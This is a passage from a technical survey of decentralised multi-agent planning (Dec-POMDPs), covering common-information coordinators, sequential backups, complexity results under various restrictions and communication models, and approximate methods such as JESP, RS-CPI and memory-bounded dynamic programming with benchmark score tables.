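In their first example, which has a single step, two agents see a shared bit and each also sees a private bit. Each then chooses one of two actions. An agent can see four combinations of bits, so it has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and there are 256 pairs of strategies. The coordinator knows the shared bit, so it only has to choose one of four rules per agent for turning the private bit into an action, which gives 16 pairs. It makes this choice separately for each value of the shared bit, so it compares 16 + 16 = 32 pairs instead of 256.

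Over several steps, the coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP. Its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are whatever the agents newly share. The hidden state includes the agents' private information, so the coordinator needs a belief about both that information and the environment.

A few numbers can be enough to describe this belief. Mahajan and Mannan describe two devices that transmit over the same channel. Each can store one packet, and only that device knows whether it has one. Both see which devices transmitted at the previous step and, if either did, whether the channel was busy. A device without a packet can't transmit, so a prescription only has to specify whether it should transmit if it has one, which leaves four pairs of prescriptions at each step. Packets arrive at the two devices independently, so a device can't infer anything about its partner from what it stored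 in the past. The coordinator's belief then consists of three probabilities, one for each device having a packet and one for the channel being busy.

The amount of common information determines what kind of problem the coordinator has to solve:

| What the agents share | What a prescription is | What the coordinator's belief covers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | One action for each agent | The state |
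| Some observations | A rule for each agent's private information | The state and the private information |
| Nothing | A full decision rule for each agent | The state and the joint history |

The problem is a centralised POMDP if the agents share everything. If they share nothing, the coordinator's belief is the occupancy state, which evolves deterministically because the coordinator receives no observations.

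The designer's approach still works when the agents have common information, but it doesn't use that information. The designer has to choose rules for every possible value of the common information at once, while the coordinator can choose them separately for each value.

### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

Even with a good summary of the past, the planner still has to find the best joint decision rule at each occupancy state. FB-HSVI chooses the rules for all agents together. Peralez and colleagues choose them one agent at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. This loses nothing in principle, since

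max over δ₁ and δ₂ of Q(ξ, δ₁, δ₂) = max over δ₁ of [ max over δ₂ of Q(ξ, δ₁, δ₂) ]

where Q is the value of using those two rules now and the best ones afterwards.

Peralez and colleagues split each time step into *n* planning steps, one for each agent, so a problem with two agents and 100 time steps takes 200 planning steps. At each planning step, the hidden state includes the actions that earlier agents' rules prescribe. The team receives its reward and observations only after the planner has chosen the last agent's rule.

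The advantage is that the planner can now choose a rule history by history. Suppose it has a linear function β that gives the value of each action if everything still to be chosen is fixed, including the rules of later agents. The best action for agent *i* after the local history ōᵢ is the action *a* that maximises

Σ ξ(s, **ō**) · β(s, **ō**, a)

where the sum runs over all states and all joint histories in which agent *i* has observed ōᵢ. The agent's choices after different histories contribute to separate sums, just as they do for a lone agent. The planner repeats this for each linear function it has stored and keeps the rule with the highest value.

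This update is called a backup. For DecTiger, the table compares the number of joint decision rules with the number of actions the planner has to compare if it chooses one agent's rule at a time, for each stored function:

| Steps already fixed | Entries in the occupancy state | Joint decision rules | Actions compared one agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 81 | 12 |
| 5 | 2,048 | about 3.4 × 10^30 | 192 |
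| 11 | 8,388,608 | about 1.9 × 10^1954 | 12,288 |

Peralez and colleagues prove that a sequential backup takes time polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored functions. A simultaneous backup can take time doubly exponential in the horizon if the planner tries every joint rule. In practice, planners use mixed-integer programs to avoid trying them all.

### Why the problem is still hard

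Faster backups are consistent with the NEXP-hardness of Dec-POMDPs, because the occupancy state grows exponentially with the horizon. By the last decision of ten-step Box Pushing, it could have about 3.8 × 10^14 entries if no histories merged. A backup that takes polynomial time in the size of the occupancy state can therefore still take exponential time in the horizon, and the planner may need very many backups.

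It may also need many linear functions. In DecTiger with five steps fixed and one to go, choosing agent 1's rule exactly can require a function for each of the 3^32 (about 1.9 × 10^15) rules that agent 2 might follow. With fewer functions, the backup is fast but may not find the best rule. In the game where the agents earn 2 if both play *a* and 6 if both play *b*, suppose the planner has only the function for agent 2 playing *a*. The planner then chooses *a* for agent 1 as well, and the team earns 2. A backup that was always exact and took polynomial time in the size of the occupancy state would show that P = NP, because it would solve the one-step team problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete.

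### Sequential and simultaneous planning compared

Peralez and colleagues tested both approaches with oSARSA, a learning algorithm that plans over occupancy states and stores only one linear function per step. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes tries rules from simple policies, such as random ones, and sometimes accepts a change that makes the joint policy worse. The simultaneous version chooses joint rules with a mixed-integer program. Each run had one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the scores are the best of three runs. The last column gives the scores they list for FB-HSVI:

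| Problem | Horizon | Sequential | Simultaneous | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing | 10 | 224.26 | 219.19 | 223.74 |
| | 20 | 470.43 | 441.98 | 458.10 |
| | 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 |
| | 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | Not available |
| Mars Rover | 10 | 26.31 | 24.47 | 26.31 |
| | 100 | 255.18 | Out of time | 249.92 |
| Small grid | 100 | 78.37 | 78.31 | 75.92 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.35 | Out of time | 94.24 |
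| DecTiger | 20 | 30.37 | 30.37 | 28.75 |
| | 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 90.76 | 90.76 | 90.76 |

The sequential version matched or beat the other two on every problem. Its biggest advantage was on 100-step Box Pushing, where it scored 25% more than the simultaneous version. Agents that learned independently scored at most 600 on that problem.

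These scores don't show how close the policies are to optimal. oSARSA is guaranteed to find an epsilon-optimal policy only as its running time goes to infinity, and it computes no upper bound. In 20-step DecTiger, for example, all three methods scored below 32.98, which the agents could achieve by following the best three-step policy (value 5.1908) five times and then the best five-step policy (value 7.0264). The values can be added because the three-step policy treats left and right alike, so the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door each time the agents start again. FB-HSVI therefore can't have closed the gap between its upper and lower bounds at that horizon.

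The ten-step Box Pushing scores are harder to explain. FB-HSVI stopped with a gap of at most 0.01, which should mean no joint policy can earn more than about 223.75, yet the sequential version scored 224.26. Either one result is wrong or the two programs solved slightly different versions of the problem. Peralez and colleagues report the difference as an improvement and don't explain it.

The sequential version's advantage is clearest in larger teams. With seven recycling robots, the simultaneous version ran out of time even for two steps, while the sequential version scored 185.50 over ten steps. In five-agent DecTiger, the simultaneous version managed two steps but not four, while the sequential version produced policies for up to ten. Some of those policies are poor. The eight-step policy scores −5.43, but the team could score −4.16 by listening for four steps, ignoring what it heard,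 and then following the four-step policy that the same method found.

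## Which restrictions on the problem, or on who knows what, lower its complexity?

Many real teams don't need the full generality of a Dec-POMDP. Two rovers on opposite sides of a crater can't get in each other's way, and most robots can talk at least some of the time. Some restrictions of this kind make planning much easier, while others that look just as strong leave it NEXP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, and Allen and Zilberstein classify many of the cases for Dec-MDPs with a finite horizon:

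| Restriction | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The team earns its reward for reaching a goal | NEXP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Each agent has its own separate reward | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Separate rewards, and agents interact only through certain events | NEXP-complete, but in NP if there are few such events | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Separate rewards, and agents affect only which actions are available to others | NEXP-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
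| Independent transitions and observations | NP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Independent transitions and observations, one goal, equal action costs | P-complete, with a caveat below | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete | Allen and Zilberstein |
| Messages at a price | NEXP-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Free, instant sharing of all observations | P-complete | Goldman and Zilberstein |

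### Agents that share only a reward

Suppose two robots on a grid want to meet as soon as possible. Each always knows its own position but can't see the other. The state splits into two local states, s = (s₁, s₂), and each robot's moves affect only its own:

Pr(s₁′, s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂)

Transitions are independent if each robot's next local state depends only on its own current local state and action. Two robots that could push the same obstacle from opposite sides would not meet this condition. Observations are independent if what each robot observes depends only on its own local states and action, which would not hold if one robot could switch on a light that changed what the other saw.

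In a Dec-MDP with both kinds of independence, each agent's observation reveals its own local state. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the agent then needs to know only that state and the time, so it can forget the rest of its history. Dibangoye and colleagues give a simpler proof, which works backwards from the last step. Nothing that one agent does affects what the other sees, so agent 1's history contains no information about agent 2's, and Pr(ō₂ | ō₁) = Pr(ō₂). Agent 1's best last action is therefore the one that maximises

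Σ Pr(ō₂) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, π₂(ō₂))

where the sum runs over agent 2's histories and s₂ is the last local state in each. Agent 1's own history enters only through its current state, s₁. One step earlier, agent 1's action affects its future only through s₁′, whose probability depends on s₁ and a₁, so the same argument applies, and so on back to the start. (The agents' starting states have to be known or independent. If the robots started at random but always in the same row, each could learn something about the other by remembering where it began.)

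On a 3 × 3 grid with ten steps, a robot's policy needs only 90 entries, one for each position and time, whereas a policy based on whole histories would need about 436 million, one for each sequence of positions. With five possible moves, each robot still has about 8 × 10^62 possible 90-entry policies, but a computer can check any pair of them quickly, so the threshold question is in NP.

The problem is NP-hard because the reward can still depend on the agents' joint decisions. For example, the two-bit CHSH game has independent transitions and observations. So does the one-step team problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved NP-complete, if the environment draws each agent's observation independently. Even so, exact planners can handle larger teams in this class. Dibangoye and colleagues solved problems with up to ten agents by combining heuristic search with constraint optimisation.

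The result requires the agents' combined observations to reveal the state. Without that condition, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because any single-agent POMDP can be put in this class by adding a second agent that does nothing. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem is easier than NEXP.

### Goals

Having a goal doesn't make the general problem easier, because a goal can encode the tiling puzzle. Goldman and Zilberstein add a final state to the tiling construction that the agents reach only if their tiles obey the rules.

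A goal helps more if the agents also have independent transitions and observations. Suppose there is a single goal, such as both rovers reaching the lander by the deadline, and every action costs the same until a rover arrives. Goldman and Zilberstein argue that each rover should then minimise its own expected number of steps. Each rover therefore faces an ordinary MDP, so they conclude that the problem is P-complete.

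The argument works if the quickest route is also the most likely to get a rover there in time, as on a grid where a failed move leaves the rover where it was. But the quickest route can be less reliable. Suppose the team has three steps, each step costs a rover 1 until it arrives, and the team's reward for both rovers arriving is 10. Each rover can take a shortcut that gets it there in one step half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck, or a safe route that always takes three steps. The shortcut has a lower expected cost (2 instead of 3), but if both rovers take it, the team can expect 10 × 0.25 − 4 = −1.5. If both take the safe route, the team earns 10 − 6 = 4. How much reliability is worth to one rover depends on how likely the other is to arrive, so they can't always plan separately. The published proof doesn't cover such cases.

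When there are several possible goals, a rover that has had bad luck on the way to one meeting point may do better to head for another, even though its partner won't know it has switched. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore add the condition that switching goals is never beneficial. Their algorithm computes a pair of policies for each goal and keeps the best pair.

### Interactions that look harmless

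If the agents' transitions, observations and rewards are all independent, the Dec-MDP splits into separate MDPs. Independent rewards alone don't lower the complexity. The penalty in the tiling construction depends on both agents' tiles, but Allen and Zilberstein rebuild the construction so that each agent's reward depends only on its own local state and action. The agents can still change each other's local states, which is enough to enforce the tiling rules.

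In two other models, the agents barely interact. In one, each agent knows its own local state and works on its own task, but certain events in one task can affect the other. For instance, one rover might be able to collect a sample only after its partner has drilled. This problem is NEXP-complete if the number of such dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but it is in NP if the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

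In the other model, agents can affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein describe two people who share a rowboat but otherwise ignore each other. Once one has rowed across the stream, the other can't. Researchers already knew that this kind of problem was NP-hard, and Allen and Zilberstein prove that it is NEXP-complete. Their construction stores each agent's choices in the other's local state, then uses the available actions to penalise tiles that don't match.

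### Sharing observations at intervals, late or for a price

Free and instant sharing of observations turns a Dec-POMDP into a centralised POMDP, which lowers the complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The same sharing turns a Dec-MDP into an ordinary MDP.

If agents pool their observations only every K steps, they have to follow a K-step joint policy in between. If the agents in 12-step DecTiger pooled their observations every three steps, the planner would choose among 4,782,969 joint policies at the start of each three-step block, for each belief the team might hold. Pooling every six steps would raise that number to about 1.3 × 10^60. A longer overall horizon adds blocks but doesn't increase the number of policies to choose from in each one. The state space of Ooi and Wornell's 1996 dynamic programming method for this kind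 of sharing grows doubly exponentially with K.

A constant delay in sharing observations has a similar effect. If each agent learns its partners' observations *k* steps late, its private history is never longer than *k* observations. The number of joint decision rules for each shared history then grows doubly exponentially with *k*, but not with the horizon. In DecTiger, this number rises from 81 for a one-step delay to about 43 million for a three-step delay.

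Goldman and Zilberstein also study agents that incur a penalty for communicating. After each action and observation, an agent can send a message or stay silent, and if either agent starts an exchange, both learn the full state. In a Dec-MDP where every message carries the same penalty, the agents lose nothing by only ever sending their latest observation or staying silent. If penalties vary, a message with a smaller penalty may do just as well. For example, a robot might send only one of its coordinates or its distance from a landmark.

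Letting agents communicate doesn't lower the worst-case complexity, because the penalty for sending messages may be so large that the best policy never sends any. With independent transitions and observations, the problem remains NP-complete when agents can communicate. Each agent then has to remember the last state the team shared, as well as its own current state and the time.

### Informative observations and specified sharing

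With stronger assumptions, planners can find near-optimal joint policies in quasi-polynomial time, such as N^(log N), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^N. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, start by assuming that the agents' combined observations are informative. For some γ > 0 and any two beliefs b and b′,

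‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

The left-hand side adds up the differences between the observation probabilities that the two beliefs predict, and the right-hand side adds up the differences between the beliefs themselves. A sensor that reports the true state with probability γ and a random state otherwise satisfies this condition. In DecTiger, γ is 0.7 when both agents listen. After one of them opens a door, the next sounds carry no information, so γ is 0 and the standard problem doesn't meet the condition.

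Next, the agents must share information in one of five ways. To find a near-optimal joint policy, and not just an approximate equilibrium that no agent can improve much alone, most of these need further conditions:

| What the agents share | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| All observations and actions, at once | None |
| All actions and agent 1's observations at once, and agent 2's observations one step late | None |
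| Agent 1's observations and actions at once, and agent 2's observations *d* steps late | Only agent 1 affects the state, and the reward is a sum of one term for each agent's action |
| All observations, *d* steps late | No agent affects the state, and the reward is a sum of one term for each agent's action |
| All observations and actions, one step late | Each agent has its own local state, observations and reward, which the others don't affect |

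The delay *d* has to be constant or grow no faster than the logarithm of the horizon.

Liu and Zhang show that the assumptions of informative observations and information sharing are both necessary in general. With only one of them, even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard.

The method works because informative observations make old ones less important, so a belief based only on recent shared information soon comes close to one based on all of it. The planner can therefore work backwards using only a short stretch of recent shared history, whose length grows only logarithmically with the horizon. The method also requires that, given what the agents have shared, the probabilities of the state and of their private information don't depend on their earlier policies. This is true of all five arrangements.

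For agents that have to learn the model from experience, Liu and Zhang bound the time and the number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium by

(AO)^(C γ⁻⁴ log(ShO/γε)) · log(1/δ)

A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and C is an unspecified constant. The factor γ⁻⁴ is about 4 when γ is 0.7 but 10,000 when γ is 0.1, so the guarantee has little practical use when observations are very noisy.

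The further conditions also remove most of the need for coordination. In the last two rows of the table, no agent's action affects another agent's state or reward, so each agent can plan separately. In the third row, agent 2's actions affect only its own part of the reward. Only the second row allows both private information and an arbitrary shared reward, and the private information there is a single observation.

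This second arrangement is an example of nested information, because agent 2 knows everything that agent 1 knows. Nesting lets the planner choose actions in sequence. Let q(o₂, a₁, a₂) be the expected reward from now on if agent 2's latest observation is o₂, weighted by the probability of o₂. The planner computes

max over a₁ of [ Σ max over a₂ of q(o₂, a₁, a₂) ]

where the sum runs over agent 2's possible observations. If both agents have three actions and agent 2 has *m* possible observations, this takes 9m comparisons instead of the 3^(m+1) needed to try every joint decision rule. If neither agent's information includes the other's, this step is NP-hard, because it contains the one-step team problem.

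### Choosing what to share

Liu and colleagues extend this approach to agents that share some information automatically and can pay to share more. They assume informative observations, as before, and that the planner can solve the team problem at each single step in polynomial time. They also make four assumptions about information and show that the problem is hard in general if any one of them fails while the rest hold:

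| Assumption | Complexity without it |
|---|---|
| The automatic sharing is quasi-classical, so an agent that another's action can influence also knows the information behind that action | PSPACE-hard |
| Agents decide what else to share using only what everyone already knows | NP-hard |
| Agents don't use or share past actions that had no effect on the state | NP-hard |
| If we leave out any one agent's observations, the rest can still distinguish any two beliefs | PSPACE-hard |

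In return, the problem stays quasi-classical however much the agents choose to share. For certain standard kinds of automatic sharing, including sharing with a one-step delay, the planner can find an epsilon-optimal combination of actions and messages in quasi-polynomial time. Some of these kinds of sharing again need further conditions on the transitions, observations and rewards. The result is epsilon-optimal only among policies that meet the second assumption, so an agent can't decide to send a message because of something only it has seen.

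The method also covers some of the quasi-classical Dec-POMDPs that Liu and Zhang had ruled out, in which the agents' beliefs depend on their earlier policies. If everyone knows the information on which an agent acted, the planner treats the action as known to everyone too. This makes the beliefs independent of earlier policies. It doesn't raise the best achievable value, because the agents could already have worked out the action from the policy. The planner can then convert its solution back to the original problem.

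Liu and colleagues tested a version of DecTiger with rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a one-step delay in sharing. Over ten steps, agents that shared nothing beyond this delayed information scored 3.31. With message penalties of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, they scored 3.37, 3.51 and 3.69 after deductions, and with free sharing they scored 3.87. On a 3 × 3 grid, however, agents with free sharing scored only 0.15 over ten steps, while those with a 0.01 penalty scored 1.03. Since free information can't lower the best possible score, the learning algorithm must have missed much better policies.

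### Communication that comes and goes

In the models so far, the agents' actions don't affect whether the communication channel works. But a ship may have to leave a jammed area before it can report what it has seen. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* introduces a model for such cases, the semi-decentralised POMDP, in which the state and the agents' actions determine the probability that they can communicate. Agents in contact pool their histories on a "blackboard" and use it to choose a joint action, while the others act on their own histories.

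The model's special cases include Dec-POMDPs, where agents are never in contact, and centralised POMDPs, where they always are. It can also represent delayed and costly communication. Solving it is NEXP-complete, since it is at least as hard as solving a Dec-POMDP and its policies are still at most exponentially long.

RS-SDA∗, the exact algorithm for this model, adapts the small-step search of RS-MAA∗:

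1. Take the partial policy with the highest estimate. If it is complete, return it.
2. If it has an action for every history at the current step, work out which histories the agents could have at the next step and how likely they are to have shared them.
3. Merge equivalent private histories, as RS-MAA∗ does, and merge shared histories that lead to the same belief about the state.
4. Choose a joint action for one shared history, or a single agent's action for one private history, and create a new partial policy for each option.
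5. Estimate the value of each new policy and return to step 1.

For shared histories, the estimate assumes that the agents will stay in contact from then on. The planner can compute this value by working backwards over beliefs and store the results for reuse. It then combines them with estimates for private histories, weighted by the probability of contact. The combined estimate is never too low, so the final policy is optimal.

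The tests used standard benchmarks with added rules for communication, and a new problem in which an aircraft and a ship evacuate a patient together:

| Problem | Horizon | When agents can communicate | Value with no communication | With these rules | With full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 10 | 75% of the time when both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 5 | When both fight the same fire | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
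| Box Pushing | 4 | When both are in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 |
| Mars Rover | 6 | On the right-hand side of the grid | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars Rover | 6 | Near unfinished sites that need one rover | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars Rover | 6 | Near unfinished sites that need both rovers | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | When one has reached the patient or hospital and the other is nearby | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

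(The paper's description of its DecTiger variant gives a hearing accuracy of 0.75, but the value with no communication matches the standard problem, where it is 0.85.)

The value of communication depends heavily on where the agents can talk. In the Mars Rover problem, contact near sites that need both rovers is worth almost as much as full communication, because the rovers have to act together there, while contact near sites that one rover can handle alone adds nothing at this horizon. In the evacuation problem, brief contact at the two handover points closes 92% of the gap between no communication and full communication.

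Occasional communication can also make planning faster, because the agents' private histories start afresh each time the agents share them. With occasional communication, RS-SDA∗ solved ten-step DecTiger in under a second, while RS-MAA∗ took 271 seconds without communication. But when few histories merge, the extra cases slow the search down. The six-step Mars Rover problem took 143 seconds with communication only near the one-rover sites, compared with 4 seconds with no communication and 3 with full communication.

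## How do planners find good policies without proving them optimal?

A planner that doesn't have to prove its policy optimal can handle 100 steps or more on problems where exact planners stop at about ten. It saves work by taking shortcuts that may keep it from finding the best policy. It can improve one agent at a time, which risks missing changes that several agents have to make together. It can also discard most of the partial policies it builds, or limit what each agent remembers.

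### Improving one agent at a time

Nair and colleagues' Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP) starts from a random joint policy and replaces each agent's policy in turn with a best response to the others' policies. It stops when the joint policy is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no agent can improve it by changing only its own policy.

With two agents, the planner can find a best reply by working backwards over the agent's possible beliefs, in time that grows like

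|S|² · (|A₁| · |Ω₁| · |Ω₂|)^h

In DecTiger, each extra step multiplies this by 12, so the growth is only singly exponential. On a 2003 desktop computer, JESP took 318 seconds for three steps when it tried every local policy, but 30 seconds for seven steps when it worked backwards. The number of replies is harder to limit, because in the worst case the search passes through every joint policy before it stops.

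A person-by-person optimal policy can also be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. In the game where the agents earn 2 if both play *a* and 6 if both play *b*, we could raise the 6 to a million and the search might still stop at 2. The usual remedy is to restart the search from several random policies. With restarts, JESP found the best two-step policy in the version of DecTiger where it had sometimes got stuck.

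### Optimism and cautious updates

Sinha and colleagues try to steer this kind of search towards better stopping points. Their method, risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), makes two changes to the best reply. The first is to give extra weight to good outcomes. Instead of the expected reward E[X], an agent maximises

(1/λ) · log E[e^(λX)]

A larger λ puts more weight on high rewards, and as λ falls to 0 the formula approaches E[X]. In the game above, where mismatched actions earn −10, agent 1's ordinary best reply is *a* if agent 2 plays *a* with probability 0.9. With λ = 1, the formula gives 1.89 for *a* and 3.70 for *b*. Agent 1 then chooses *b*, agent 2 replies with *b*, and the team earns 6.

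Optimism can't help if agent 2 is certain to play *a*, because agent 1 then gets −10 from *b* whatever λ is. The second change therefore stops the agents from committing too early, by moving each policy only part of the way towards the best reply:

new policy = (1 − α) · old policy + α · best reply

With α = 0.1, an agent that plays *a* 90% of the time and whose best reply is *a* will then play it 91% of the time instead of 100%.

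RS-CPI also limits each agent to a few memory states. At every step, the agent uses its latest observation and its memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. The planner works as follows:

1. Start with random policies and a positive λ.
2. Go through the time steps from last to first, updating the agents' rules for each step as described above.
3. Lower λ and repeat. Once λ reaches 0, continue until the policies stop changing.

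For a fixed number of agents, each pass takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of memory states, and storage grows linearly with the horizon. Sinha and colleagues prove that the search converges for any fixed λ and α, but their theorem doesn't bound the number of passes.

The theorem guarantees only that no agent can improve the joint policy by changing its rule for a single time step, which is weaker than person-by-person optimality. In six-step DecTiger, for example, the search without cautious updates stopped at −12, the value of always listening. One agent could raise this to −6.28 by opening a door at the last step if its last two sounds agreed. This requires changing its rules for two time steps, so that it stores a sound at one and uses it at the next, and neither change helps without the other.

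Sinha and colleagues tested each change separately, with two memory states per agent. These are the scores for 100 steps:

| Problem | Neither change | Optimism only | Cautious updates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | −200.00 | −200.00 | 91.93 | 120.30 |
| Recycling robots | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.40 | 308.79 |
| Box Pushing | 753.44 | 597.68 | 771.35 | 2352.18 |
| Mars Rover | 178.40 | 249.29 | 178.60 | 252.63 |

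Box Pushing clearly needs both. The comparison may favour the full method, since every version used the settings that Sinha and colleagues had chosen for that method.

More memory usually raised the scores:

| Memory states per agent | DecTiger, 100 steps | Box Pushing, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.01 | 2228.57 |
| 2 | 120.30 | 2352.18 |
| 3 | 145.14 | 2410.70 |
| 4 | 152.04 | 2421.33 |

An agent with one memory state knows only the time and its latest observation. This is nearly enough in Box Pushing, because each robot can choose its next action from what it sees. It moves forward until it sees the other robot, turns to face the large box, and pushes.

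DecTiger needs memory, but two memory states are enough for a much better policy than any in the table. An agent can store its first sound and compare it with the second, which lets it repeat the best three-step policy 33 times. If both agents do this and then listen once more, they earn about 169.3. The search found the repeated policy for nine steps but missed it for 100, so the low score at 100 steps comes from the search, not from a lack of memory.

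### Large problems where only the start is uncertain

*Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) adapts JESP to problems where nothing happens by chance after the start. In one of its test problems, two robots cross a grid of roads to reach their goals. Some roads may be blocked, and a robot can find out whether a road is blocked only by going to one end of it. If the blocked roads are known, the result of every action can be predicted with certainty.

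If the partners follow fixed deterministic controllers, the remaining agent also faces a deterministic problem. Its observations can rule out possible starting states but never add new ones, and specialised solvers exploit this. The IDPP planner first gives each agent a policy that would suit it if its partners could see the whole state. It then computes each agent's best reply in turn, as JESP does.

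The table compares IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier JESP variant that finds its replies by random simulation. In the second test problem, two robots collect boxes and deliver them to marked squares. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Problem | States | Observations per agent | MCJESP | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 3 × 3 grid | 2,600 | 279 | 874 in 159 s | 913 in 2 s |
| Roads, 5 × 5 grid | Over 10 million | 1,830 | 531 in 4,116 s | 873 in 1,707 s |
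| Boxes, 4 × 3 grid | 4,700 | 166 | 178 in 384 s | 184 in 2 s |
| Boxes, 5 × 5 grid | 2.8 million | 1,750 | 237 in 8,510 s | 316 in 4,662 s |

The exact planner MAA∗ ran out of memory on the smallest road problem, even with a horizon of ten. A JESP variant that computes its replies more exactly scored slightly higher than IDPP on the two small problems (918 and 186), but You and colleagues couldn't run it on the larger ones.

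IDPP searches only for person-by-person optimality and doesn't compute an upper bound. But in the road problem, each robot earns 500 for reaching its goal and loses reward by travelling, so the team can't earn more than 1,000. A score of 873 is therefore at least 87% of the optimum.

### Keeping a fixed number of trees

Exact dynamic programming runs out of memory because it keeps every policy tree that might be useful for some belief. Sven Seuken and Shlomo Zilberstein's memory-bounded dynamic programming, from 2007, keeps only a fixed number of trees per agent. At each step, working back from the last, the planner does the following:

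1. Build every tree that is one step deeper and continues with the trees kept so far.
2. Simulate a simple policy from the start, such as a random one, to find beliefs about the state that are likely at this point.
3. For each of these beliefs, keep the combination of trees with the highest value, and discard the rest.

After the last round, it returns the best combination for b₀. It can then run again with this solution as the policy in step 2.

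If each agent in DecTiger keeps three trees, each round builds 3 × 3² = 27 new trees per agent and compares 729 pairs, however deep the trees are. The running time therefore grows linearly with the horizon. Seuken reports solving the broadcast channel problem for 100,000 steps within 24 hours.

The computation still grows exponentially with the number of observations. An agent that keeps K trees builds |A| · K^|Ω| new ones. If two agents each have two actions, five observations and five trees, the planner has to compare about 39 million pairs of new trees. The improved version builds branches only for the most likely observations. For example, a robot that has just turned away from a door is unlikely to see the door next. The planner fills in the missing branches afterwards, choosing for each the available tree that gives the highest value.

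In Box Pushing with three trees per agent, using three of the five observations reduces the number of pairs from 944,784 to 11,664. Each time step took about 500 seconds with three observations and 30 seconds with two. If the planner always uses the same number of observations, its running time is polynomial in everything except the number of agents. It remains exponential in that number because the planner compares combinations of every agent's trees.

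Ignoring unlikely observations lowers the value by at most

h² · (1 − p) · (R_max − R_min)

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and p is the lowest total probability that the chosen observations ever have. This guarantee is weak. Any two policies differ by at most h · (R_max − R_min), so the bound is useful only if h · (1 − p) is less than 1. With p = 0.95, that rules out horizons of 20 or more.

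The bound also does not include the loss from discarding trees. Planners for a single agent can limit that loss by sampling beliefs densely enough, but in a team, a tree's value also depends on which trees the partners will follow, and the planner hasn't chosen those yet.

Without a full bound, good results can look optimal when they aren't. The scores on the broadcast channel suggested to Seuken and Zilberstein that their method was optimal at every horizon. Their method scored 90.29 for 100 steps, but FB-HSVI later reached 90.76.

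### Searching for controllers

A finite-state controller stays the same size however long the agents act. Bernstein and colleagues use policy iteration to build controllers for discounted problems with no final step. Each round has three parts:

1. Compute the value of the current controllers by solving linear equations.
2. Give each agent a new node for every combination of an action and a choice of existing node after each observation.
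3. Remove any node that a mixture of others can replace without loss, and adjust the probabilities in the remaining nodes if this raises their value.

With enough rounds, this comes within any chosen ε of the optimum, whatever the starting state. The planner can stop after round *t* if

γ^(t+1) · R / (1 − γ) ≤ ε

where R is the largest reward or penalty in absolute terms. In DecTiger, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that takes 87 rounds. If each agent starts with one node and the planner removes none, each has 4 nodes after one round, 52 after two and 8,164 after three. Removing nodes slows this growth but usually not by enough, so in practice the planner runs out of memory before it reaches the guarantee.

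Bernstein and colleagues therefore give a heuristic version. It samples beliefs that are likely to arise from the known start if the other agents follow fixed policies, and keeps only the controller nodes that are useful at those beliefs. This produces smaller controllers with higher values before memory runs out, but it is no longer guaranteed to converge to the optimum.

A planner can also fix the number of nodes in each controller in advance. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2012) formulates the search for the best controllers of a given size as a non-linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities in each controller and the value of each combination of state and nodes. A solver maximises the value at the start, subject to the equations that define those values. The equations multiply unknowns together, so the solver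 may stop at a local optimum. You et al. identify poor local optima as a common weakness of methods that optimise controllers this way.

Genetic search avoids the equations. It scores a population of controllers, then alters and combines the best to make new ones. Barış Eker and Levent Akin's 2013 version found the best policies then known for several benchmarks, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of its policies either.

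### Remembering only recent observations

The planner in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, by Wietze Koops, Sebastian Junges and Nils Jansen, lets each agent use only its last *k* observations. In Box Pushing, each observation is one of five possibilities, so with *k* = 3 the planner has at most 125 cases to consider for each agent at each step, however long the agent has been acting. The planner then merges any of these cases that it can treat alike without further loss.

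The planner searches for a policy in the same small steps as RS-MAA∗, but it computes its estimates by looking only a few steps ahead. For the remaining steps, it assumes that the agents see the state or always earn the highest possible reward. It also has a budget of L expansions per time step and drops partial policies that have fallen behind schedule. It therefore always finds a complete policy within h · L expansions, although that policy may be poor. For 100-step Box Pushing, three quick runs took 9 seconds in total, and three more thorough ones took 401 seconds.

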